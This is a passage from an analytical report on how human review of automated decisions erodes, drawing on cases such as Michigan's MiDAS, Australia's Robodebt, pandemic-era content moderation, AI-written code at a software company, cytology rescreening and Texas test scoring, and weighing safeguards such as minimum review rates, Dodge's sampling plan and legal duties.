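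The rebound on Instagram is weaker evidence that reviewers were the cause because the categories also changed. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, Facebook had first counted some suicide and self-injury posts as violent content, and moved them to the right category after it regained some reviewers in early September. The original figures therefore exaggerate the fall. Facebook also widened its rules in the third quarter to cover more graphic images of self-injury, which would have raised the count even with no extra reviewers.

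Facebook's longer record fits Rosen's explanation less well. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports 5 million actions on suicide and self-injury in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. The largest drop, of about two thirds, came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March. Even if all action had stopped on March 1, that quarter's total should have fallen by only about a third, so something else must have caused much of the drop.

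Facebook also lost much of its ability to notice mistakes. It often couldn't offer appeals, and the number of appeals it recorded fell to almost zero. It stopped estimating how much violence and adult nudity users saw because, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), removing harmful content took priority over measurement. Staff looked at user feedback in bulk and restored some posts without a formal appeal, including 533,000 removed under the terrorism rules. That was about 6% of the 8.7 million posts Facebook acted on under those rules in the quarter, whereas YouTube restored 1.4% of the videos it removed. But the two companies count differently, and Facebook may have restored a large batch after finding a single fault.

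YouTube and Facebook lost reviewers in the same month, but YouTube's mistakes were easier to see. Owners complained when YouTube removed their harmless videos, but Facebook sent no notice that anyone could appeal when it failed to act on a self-injury post.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, with no emergency forcing the change, Michigan's unemployment agency removed people from decisions about whether claimants had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, made those decisions instead. University of Michigan (2024) lists greater efficiency, less fraud and more revenue as the state's aims. The system cost $47 million, and fraud findings jumped as soon as it started. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*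 (2026) reports that the agency demanded roughly five times the benefits it had paid.

Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| About 22,000 fraud findings in a state review published in December 2016 | 93% wrong |
| 40,195 fraud findings by the algorithm alone | 85% wrong |
| Fraud findings that people appealed | 92% not upheld |

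The 85% figure comes from testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, and the appeals figure from Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People choose whether to appeal, so the appeals figure is the weakest guide to the cases that weren't appealed. The 85% and 93% figures are consistent if the 22,000 cases were among the 40,195. In that case, about 75% of the remaining 18,000 findings were wrong, so the 22,000 had a higher error rate than average and 93% is too high for the system as a whole. The University of Michigan's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused also looks slightly high, since 85% of 40,195 is about 34,000.

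All of these rates describe accusations of fraud. They don't mean that MiDAS got 85% or 93% of all its decisions wrong, because most claims never led to an accusation.

A 44% error rate is often quoted for findings in which staff had some part, but it is harder to trace to a published review than the other figures. If it is right, the error rate was about half as high with staff involved as without them, though nearly half of the accusations were still false. It wouldn't prove that staff caused the difference, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random and they may have received clearer ones. They may also have worked from the same bad records as the software.

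Bad records are the main rival explanation for the false accusations. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a major problem with importing data. MiDAS often accused people without the information needed to decide their cases. Better data might have prevented many false accusations without extra staff.

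Still, a small amount of review would have been enough to find the fault. If 85% of findings were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain eight or nine false accusations on average. A reviewer who checked ten files in the first week could have raised the alarm, even with only a modest chance of spotting each mistake. The argument for human review is unusually strong here because the software failed so often and in the same way.

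The agency's one source of feedback, appeals, worked badly. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked above 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). Another audit found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time. Wrong accusations also brought in money, whereas a false alarm at a bank usually takes up an investigator's time. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Michigan agency's contingent fund, which consists mostly of fines from fraud claims, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million.

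In the fall of 2015, the agency said employees would start to double-check the software's findings, according to a second FOX 17 (2016) report. By then it faced lawsuits, press coverage and an unfavorable audit, so the change fits the pattern of human review returning after an outside shock. The people who sued won a $20 million settlement almost nine years after the first accusations.

### Robodebt and the volume of debt notices

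Australia's government used automation to recover money from people it believed it had overpaid, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. A pilot began in early 2015, and the scheme went through several versions and names before late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs the country's welfare payments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

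The scheme relied on *income averaging*. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office holds a total for the year, which the software divided evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging assigns the student A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefits, and the software calculates a debt that doesn't exist. People who move on and off benefits seldom have the steady wage that would make averaging accurate.

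Officers had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, and could ask an employer for pay records. Robodebt made explaining the difference mainly the recipient's responsibility. According to a summary of the Commission's account in Information Age, a magazine for Australian computing professionals, the department fully automated existing procedures, aiming to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as it had usually made in a year. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the removal of people a key factor in the harm.

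That target made careful review nearly impossible, without anyone having to decide separately that checks on income were unnecessary. With the same staff and 52 times as many cases, an officer who used to spend two hours on each case would have had little more than two minutes. Keeping the old checks would have required an enormous number of new officers, and hiring them would have used up much of the scheme's expected savings.

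The government had presented the scheme as a budget saving, to come largely from the debts it would recover. This created a stronger pressure against review than a limit on staff costs, because the department would have had to pay officers to check pay records, and each false debt they cancelled would have reduced the amount recovered. As in Michigan, the organization gained money when people paid debts they did not owe.

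The department learned that something might be wrong. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a February 2017 email in which an official named Taylor warned the department's secretary of "a very dramatic change" in how it assessed income and recovered debt. That month, a unit of the national science agency began studying error rates in the tax data, but the Commission found the study of limited use because the unit had accidentally received faulty data. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, records that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but that the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

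In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Commission described Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal". Some of these people had probably received too much, so the reductions don't mean the software's error rate was 100%. But averaging couldn't establish how much they had been overpaid, so none of the debts had a sound basis.

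This makes Robodebt a complicated example of missing review. Averaged debts would have been just as unlawful if officers had approved them without looking at other evidence. Review would have helped only if officers had the time to find real pay records and the authority to drop a case. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the software as "extremely rigid", with no way to depart from its coded rules. An officer required to follow the same rules could not have departed from them either.

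### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Human review at a software company can fall behind automated work even if no one removes the reviewers. Programmers submit each set of changes as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

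The company reached the target after ten months. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
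| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed and commented on more pull requests than before, even though the shares fell. For every 100 pull requests at the company before, there were about 310 afterwards. People reviewed roughly 211 of them, up from 89, and commented on 65, up from 39. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

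Comments grew by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The rest of the extra human work went into approvals without comment. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. This is what one would expect if careful review was limited by the time people had, though a reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the change carefully.

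The pressure on review came from an output target, not a spending cut. The company put no limit on the use of AI tools, and spending on the main one rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month. The target counted merged changes regardless of how carefully anyone had read them, so the fall in review didn't affect the measure of success.

The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered much more because a growing share of changes skipped commented review, which may be how the company kept up. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

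The recorded quality of the code didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. It is much weaker evidence that the error rate stayed the same, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it. If faults became twice as common and developers noticed half as large a share of them, the revert rate would stay the same. A drop in review could cause both changes.

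Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reverts had grown by a factor of 1.4, all pull requests by 1.8, and bug fixes by 2.6. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In their best check, developers who merged AI-written code opened a bug fix in the same part of the product within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other code. But they also opened a new feature there 4.8 points more often, so most of the difference seems to reflect busier developers. This check misses faults that take months to appear or that somebody else repairs.

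The company may also have been right to rely more on AI reviewers, if those reviewers catch many of the faults that people used to catch. The study doesn't measure how many they caught. Auditing a sample of the changes approved without human review would measure this better than counting reverts.

A wider dataset suggests the fall isn't universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Among changes that showed no sign of AI use, about 80% were reviewed by someone other than the change's author, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators,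 the review rate fell from about 50% before AI agents were in use to below 30%. Their earlier rate was already lower than the 80% overall, so part of the difference reflects who these contributors are.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Change in review | Measured outcome | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube and Facebook, 2020 | Pandemic | Software acted on many cases with no person checking | YouTube reversed 50% of appealed removals, up from 25%; Instagram's action on self-injury fell by about four fifths | YouTube widened its net; Facebook moved posts between categories |
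| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | New system meant to save work and raise revenue | Software issued fraud findings alone | 85% to 93% of reviewed findings were wrong | Faulty data import |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Plan to recover far more debt | Officers stopped checking income records | Government reduced all averaged debts to zero | Averaging was unsound whoever applied it |
| Software company, 2025–2026 | Mandate to double output | Share with human review fell from 89% to 68% | Share of reverts slightly lower | AI review replaced some human review, and fewer people were looking for faults |

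The two government schemes had the worst outcomes, but they also used the crudest methods, so their error rates don't indicate how a well-tested modern model would perform without review. They are more useful as evidence of how long an organization can keep making mistakes. YouTube began to restore review after about six months, Michigan after two years, and Australia's government stopped relying on averaged income alone more than four years after the pilot. YouTube had a working appeals process and nothing obvious to gain from removing harmless videos, while Michigan and Australia collected money from people they had wrongly accused and largely left those people to prove the mistake. These differences may explain why the governments took longer, but three cases can't establish that, particularly since YouTube always expected its reviewers to return.

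## Safeguards: minimum review rates and the alternatives

YouTube, Michigan and Australia changed course only after months or years of wrong decisions. A *minimum review rate*, a fixed share of cases that people must review whatever the software's confidence, should work earlier because a manager short of money can't quietly reduce it. American laboratories have had such a rule since the early 1990s, and Texas adopted one in 2023 when it began to score school essays by computer. The laboratory rule catches far fewer errors than one might expect.

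### Rechecking a tenth of negative smears

A cervical smear is a sample of cells that a technician searches under a microscope for cancer or the changes that precede it. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some American laboratories paid technicians by the slide, and that technicians who rushed were missing cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year. The federal rules that followed limit a technician to 100 slides a day, examined over at least eight hours. A supervisor or experienced colleague must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that the technician called negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The re-examined cases must include some chosen at random and some from patients at high risk.

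New York has been stricter, with a limit of 80 smears a day. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising the limit to 100 and dropping the procedure that lets a laboratory director allow an accurate technician up to 96 after notifying the state. An earlier proposal from the department (2016) counted re-examined slides toward the daily limit of whoever re-examined them. Without that provision, a laboratory could meet the 10% rule by adding rushed checks to a full day's work.

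*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial of this second look. People who rescreened negative slides found only 30% of the missed abnormalities, and none of the more serious kinds. The zero may rest on very few slides, because serious misses are rare. At the 30% rate, rescreening a tenth of the slides would catch only about 3% of all misses.

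The check also overstates the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory finds. Suppose 1,000 smears are abnormal and the technicians find 800 of them. The other 200 are among the smears they passed as negative, and a 10% sample of those contains about 20. The rescreeners find six, so the laboratory estimates that it missed 60 and concludes that it finds 93% of abnormal smears, when it finds 80%. Laboratories report figures well above 95%, according to Renshaw and colleagues, while large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. The rescreeners know that a colleague has already passed every slide, and people tend to miss what they rarely see.

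Renshaw and colleagues studied a laboratory in Montreal that did the quick review before the full screening instead of after it. One technician looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds and noted whether it needed review. Another then screened it fully without knowing the first verdict, and a pathologist settled every case that either had flagged. Because full screening had not yet removed the abnormal smears, the laboratory could measure what share of them the quick look caught. If the quick look caught 60%, each full-screening miss it exposed represented about 1.7 actual misses. By this corrected count, full screening found 85% of abnormal smears in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual technicians found between 64% and 100%. Rechecking 10% of slides with a 30% catch rate would probably have hidden that spread.

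British laboratories also favored a quick look at everything. In *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening program, Castanon (2020) reports that experts recommended a 60-second recheck of all negative slides over a normal-speed recheck of 10%, because it prevented misses just as well.

### A machine that may release slides unseen

In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how many Pap smears a machine could clear without human review. NeoPath's AutoPap began as a quality-control device for slides people had already read, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. When the company asked to use it for first screening, the FDA's advisers turned the request down in September 1996. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that NeoPath then submitted data on about 31,500 slides, and the FDA approved the new use in 1998. Oncology NEWS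 International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which the machine led to fewer misses and false alarms than existing practice.

Under an approval statement reproduced by PubAnnotation, AutoPap may release up to 25% of the slides it processes without further review, and must pick at least 15% for a second manual review. A person therefore still reviews at least three quarters of the slides, however busy the laboratory is. U.S. Bank's caps instead fixed the number of reviews and let the unreviewed share grow. The FDA also had a test of the machine's accuracy before it set the limit.

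AutoPap's successor went into use in Wales in October 2012. People had to check only about 20% of the samples it identified as negative, and Castanon names the lighter workload as its main benefit. Hologic's Genius, a newer American system, leaves more to people. The FDA describes its algorithm as a tool that assists in the review of slide images.

### Texas and the quarter of answers that people score

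Texas uses software to score written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), its school tests. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least 25% of responses go to a trained person, whose score stands. Cost was one reason the state adopted the software. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state needed about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and fewer than 2,000 the next year. The 25% minimum allowed a large cut in human scoring but limited its size.

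The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that people scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million responses to the reading and writing tests. The agency chose roughly 10% of all responses at random, another 16% because the software's confidence was low, and 2% because the answer was unusual. The human scorers didn't see the software's score, so they couldn't just agree with it.

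On short answers in the random sample, the software matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 84.8% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the software, because experts had settled some of the final scores. The software did badly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests the agency was sending people the right cases. The random sample also supplied new human scores for retraining the software during the test period, much like the review slots that Lykouris and Weng would reserve for learning.

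However, the random draw excluded essays that were blank, contained eight words or fewer, or mostly copied the passage. The software gave these essays zero, and no person reviewed them. They made up about 10% of all essays and 16% of third-grade essays. Most of the zeros were probably right, but the agency's main check on the software couldn't detect any that were wrong.

The following year, schools paid to have people rescore some tests. About 70% of the third-grade tests submitted across the state gained points, compared with 28% of all tests submitted by late July 2025. In Dallas, 85% of the submitted third-grade tests gained points, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. A gain that large would be consistent with an essay having wrongly received zero, but these essays were from a different year, and the rescoring figures don't show why the scores rose.

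The 28% is weak evidence of mistakes. Schools submit the tests they think will gain points, and the agency never lowers a score on review. In the 2024 random sample, the software exactly matched the human essay scores only 49% to 61% of the time. If half of the disagreements favored the student, ordinary variation alone would raise between a fifth and a quarter of scores. A Texas court held in July 2025 that rescoring shows whether a person and the software agree, but not which was right. The third-grade figures are much harder to explain this way.

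Rescoring can change a school's official rating. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores in December 2025, some by enough to move up a letter grade. But an unsuccessful request costs $50, and a Dallas principal doubted that many low-income families would take the risk. Selecting tests for review at random also covers students whose families don't request rescoring.

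People were still reviewing at least a quarter of the scores in 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). That year a separate annual check raised the results of 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. The essay software had scored none of the corrected answers. They were short typed answers that hadn't fitted the original scoring rules, so simple rules evidently need audits too. The agency gave the example of a student who types "ferst" for "first".

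### How many cases an audit needs

Texas drew more than 900,000 random answers, far more than it needed to measure the software's average accuracy. The precision of an audit depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on their share of the total, unless the auditors check a large part of it. If the software gets a share p of its cases wrong, the chance that n random cases are all correct is

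(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 cases would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time. An auditor who checks 300 random cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other large samples with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit. The table applies this to a rule that people must check 1% of cases.

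| Cases a day | Cases checked | Highest plausible error rate if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.003% |

Under a 1% rule, the smallest operator would learn almost nothing from a single day's checks and would need a month to collect 300. The largest operator gets far more checks than it needs for an overall figure. But if its 10 million posts fall into 500 equal groups by language and type of content, each group gets only 200 checks a day. To measure how its software handles satire in Turkish, an operator needs a few hundred checks of those posts alone.

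The company in the running example faces the same problem with the 8,000 cases it automated by lowering its confidence threshold to 0.90. If it audited 1% of all automated cases, only about 80 would come from that group. At the group's true error rate of 7.5%, the auditors would find about six mistakes, which is consistent with any rate from about 3% to 15%. The company could not tell whether the rate was above the 5% it can justify. If it audited 1,000 cases from the group instead, the range would narrow to about 6% to 9%, and the company would know that the rate was too high. At $2 a review, this audit would cost $2,000, an eighth of what the lower threshold saves in a day.

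### Dodge's plan for raising the rate when errors appear

A fixed rate stays the same whether the auditors find many errors or none. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a rule that adjusts the rate according to the results in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943). Inspectors check every item until *i* items in a row are free of defects. They then check only a random fraction *f*, and return to checking every item as soon as they find a defect.

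Suppose i is 100, f is 5%, and 1% of cases are wrong. A period of full checking then lasts 173 cases on average, because an error often restarts the count. A period of sampling lasts 2,000 cases on average, of which people check 100. Over a whole cycle, they check 273 of 2,173 cases, or 12.6%. The general formula for the share checked is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

If reviewers correct every error they find, the error rate that remains is p(1 − F).

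| Software's error rate | Share of cases checked | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2% | 28.4% | 1.43% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% |

With these settings, the remaining error rate never averages more than about 1.5%, however bad the software becomes, because the plan increases review as errors rise. In the running example, the 8,000 newly automated cases, which have a 7.5% error rate, would return to almost complete review without anyone having to admit that lowering the threshold was a mistake. An operator with excellent software could cut its review rate to little more than 5%, so the plan is fairer to operators with better software than a high fixed rate would be.

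The formula assumes that the software's error rate is steady and that checkers catch every error. If they miss 30% of errors, the share of decisions checked at a true error rate of 2% falls from 28.4% to 17.7%. A checker who never finds an error would keep the review rate at 5% permanently. The operator has a reason to prefer such a checker, since each error found triggers at least 100 more reviews. The plan is safe only if someone independent measures how well the checkers work.

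It also needs spare staff. A company that automates 80,000 cases a day would have to check about 10,000 of them at an error rate of 1% and nearly 23,000 at 2%. Dodge and Mary Torrey later published a less strict version, which returns to full checking only if a second error follows soon after the first. Factories have used such plans for decades, but applying them to automated decisions about people is still mostly a proposal.

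### Keeping a required review from becoming a formality

An operator can meet a minimum review rate without reviewing the cases that most need review. Suppose the company in the running example must review 20% of its cases. With the threshold at 0.90, only 12% go to people because of low confidence. The company can make up the other 8% with routine payments that scored 0.999, which a reviewer can clear in seconds. It would then comply even though nobody looked at the 8,000 cases it had just automated.

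Random selection prevents this, as long as someone other than the manager with the cost target draws the sample. But random checks are an expensive way to correct individual decisions. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers open about 100 files to find one mistake. That costs $200, twice what the mistake costs in the example. Random checks are worthwhile because they measure the error rate, and a few hundred or a few thousand are usually enough for that. The rest of the reviewers' time is better used on doubtful cases. Texas divides its human scoring this way, although its random share is larger than it needs to measure the error rate.

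Auditors also need the power to obtain the cases they select. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of 613 smears that laboratories had called negative before the women were found to have cervical cancer. The auditors mixed in random slides so that the experts reviewing them couldn't tell which were suspect. Laboratories refused or were unable to hand over some slides, and the final analysis covered only 61% of the suspected misses. The missing slides resembled the others on nearly every recorded feature, but a less honest operator could withhold the files that show its mistakes.

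Random selection doesn't stop nominal review. Requiring a signature doesn't either, since every PxDx denial carried a doctor's name. In *blind review*, which Texas uses, the reviewer decides without seeing the software's answer. This seems to reduce accuracy very little, since hiding the software's estimate made almost no difference in the fact-checking experiment when people handled only the doubtful statements. Blind review soon exposes a lazy essay scorer, because essay scores vary widely, but it doesn't expose a fraud reviewer who clears every payment, because nearly all payments are legitimate and the software clears most of them too.

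*Seeded cases*, which have known answers and look like ordinary work, can expose that reviewer. At least two Welsh laboratories put known abnormal slides among those awaiting a quick second look, and airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Seeding also lets auditors estimate how many mistakes they missed. If they find 70 real mistakes in 10,000 cases and catch 70% of the seeded ones, the likely total of real mistakes is 100. The estimate will be too low if the seeded mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, so an operator shouldn't choose its own seeded cases.

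A minimum time per case is easy to check, since software can log when a reviewer opens and closes a file, but the right minimum depends on the work. A limit of 100 cytology slides in eight hours allows 4.8 minutes for each. Newer machines showed technicians only the most suspicious areas of a slide, and two of them had limits of 200 and 170 slides a day. Faison (2012), an FDA scientist, objected in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* that the limit of 200 came from a study in which 22% of slides also needed a full examination. Faison calculated that each slide took about 1.35 minutes if the technician looked only at the selected areas, and about 6.15 minutes if it also needed a full examination. In a laboratory where half of the slides needed both, 200 slides would take 12.5 hours.

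The FDA had the manufacturers correct their instructions. Examining only the selected areas now counts as half a slide, a full examination counts as one, and the daily total cannot exceed 100. Under this count, the limit for the original study's mix of slides would be about 139 a day instead of 200. Faison also stressed that the maximum is not a target for everyday productivity, which suggests that some laboratories treat it as one.

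A time limit can't make a reviewer pay attention, and the Welsh laboratories' 60-second checks suggest that a brief second check can be useful. New York instead ties speed to accuracy by having each laboratory set a limit for each technician based on measured performance and reassess it at least every six months. The same approach would suit claims or fraud alerts, with seeded cases used to measure reviewers' performance.

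### When reviewers are worse than the software

A high minimum rate can also do harm. Suppose a law makes the company in the running example review 10% of the 80,000 cases that its software decides with high confidence each day. The software gets 1% of these cases wrong, and the reviewers get 3% wrong. If the reviewers' decisions replace the software's, the company pays $16,000 a day for 8,000 reviews and gets 160 more errors, which cost another $16,000. In the newer calculations by Agarwal and colleagues, the best model also did better alone than people did with its advice.

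The company can avoid most of the extra errors by treating these reviews as a measurement. When a reviewer disagrees with the software, a senior colleague decides, much as an expert settles some disagreements between scorers in Texas. If the reviewers and the software rarely make the same mistake, about 4% of the reviewed cases would need that second decision. The company would save more by checking 1,000 cases instead of 8,000. A rule that sets a number of random checks for each type of case, rather than a share of cases, would therefore be cheaper for large operators and more informative for small ones.

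A fixed share still has some advantages. Outsiders can verify it easily, and it keeps trained reviewers employed in case the software fails and people have to take over the work. An operator that reduces human review to a few hundred checks a day may not have enough reviewers left to do that.

### Having outsiders approve a new threshold

A minimum rate also lets the operator choose its own threshold, as long as enough cases reach people. Requiring an outsider to approve each change would address coverage creep more directly. It can also produce better evidence, as in the AutoPap case, where NeoPath returned with a large study after the first refusal. At U.S. Bank, by contrast, the manager of the monitoring system wrote its "independent" evaluation.

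But approval takes time. More than a year passed between the advisers' rejection of AutoPap and its approval, and if the machine was better than existing practice, the delay caused some missed cancers. A fraud team facing a new scam can't wait that long. A regulator could let operators change a threshold immediately but require them to restore the old one after 30 days unless an audit of the newly automated cases supports the change. Under this rule, Meta's emergency thresholds from October 2023 would have lapsed, or faced an audit, before the Oversight Board's decision in December. No operator appears to have tested this idea, and the evidence for the other safeguards is uneven.

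| Safeguard | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|
| Rescreening 10% of negative smears | Measured: finds about 3% of misses |
| Quick blind look before full screening | Measured: gives more realistic miss rates and exposes weak technicians |
| Quick second look at all negatives | Measured: as good at preventing misses as a 10% check |
| Outside approval of a machine and its limits | Partly measured: a large study preceded AutoPap's approval |
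| Sending a quarter of essay answers to people | Partly measured: agreement is known, but the number of wrong scores prevented isn't |
| Seeded cases, minimum time per case | In use, with little published evidence on errors prevented |
| Dodge's plan for automated decisions | Proposal, based on mathematics and factory use |
| Expiry dates for emergency thresholds | Proposal |

### Legal duties to involve a person

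Several laws require human decisions without specifying how much review is enough. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may do so, after considering the patient's medical history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Texas, Maryland and Nebraska passed related laws in 2025.

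These laws sensibly concentrate on denials, because insurers have a strong reason to check approvals themselves. If regulators enforced the laws, signing 50 denials in 10 seconds would be plainly illegal. An insurer might then pay many small claims without review, as Cigna did before PxDx. But none of these laws sets a minimum time per case, so a regulator would need the insurer's logs to show that a review was nominal. State laws also generally don't cover Medicare Advantage or employers' self-funded plans, which federal law governs. And requiring a human decision doesn't prevent a company from steering the person who makes it, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege. The laws are too new for good evidence on whether they have reduced wrong denials.

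The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to let users contest moderation decisions for at least six months. People who reported a post can also contest a decision to leave it up. Qualified staff must supervise how these complaints are decided, and the decisions can't be solely automated. However, one employee who supervises thousands of automated decisions might satisfy that wording. The duty to review also applies only when someone complains, so a platform that makes complaining tedious has fewer cases to review. The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy, but it doesn't specify how many decisions they must check to produce them.

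Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is broader. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. A company could try to get around this by adding a person who approves whatever the software suggests, but European regulators have said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. But the right belongs to the person affected by the decision, who has to know about the software to object. It doesn't help with a suspicious payment that a bank's software lets through, because the customer has no complaint.

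Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, questions whether such rules can work at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to the software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Requiring human review can then make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe and letting the agency blame the employee who approved the result.

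The laboratory evidence partly supports Green, since the 10% rule gave laboratories a reassuring figure for decades that was probably wrong. But Green's argument is stronger against relying on a person to correct each decision than against using people to measure how often software fails. A few random checks would have exposed Michigan's false fraud findings, and the fact-checking experiments showed that dividing the work carefully can also help.

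Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show by experiment that its planned oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it. This requirement would have exposed the weakness of rescreening much earlier, but it would still need a rule for what happens afterwards, because U.S. Bank's tests worked well and the bank stopped them when it didn't like the results. California's law requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically, but sets no error rate at which cases must go back to people. Dodge's plan does set one, which is its main advantage over the laws.
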